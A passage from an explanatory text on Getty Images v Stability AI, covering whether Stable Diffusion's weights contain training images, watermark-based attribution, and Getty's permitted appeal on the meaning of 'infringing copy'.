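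The court thus relied on an account of the model that both sides accepted, and did not have to decide what the weights contain. If a claimant showed that a model reproduces a particular photograph from its caption with every seed, a court would have to decide whether the weights store a copy of it. The explanations in this section don't settle that question, because the weights don't contain the photograph as an array of pixels, yet the right embedding reliably produces it.

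The case also includes a simple form of attribution, which traces an output to a group of training images without identifying any one of them. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures carried versions of Getty's watermark, and the judge reasoned that the model could have produced them only if its training data had included watermarked pictures.

In a further ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* in December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question, which she called novel and important. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings of trade mark infringement. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal was to hear Getty's case in 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in the statute. Getty could therefore win without any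 change to the technical account if the judges decide that a model made using copies is an infringing copy even if it never contained them.
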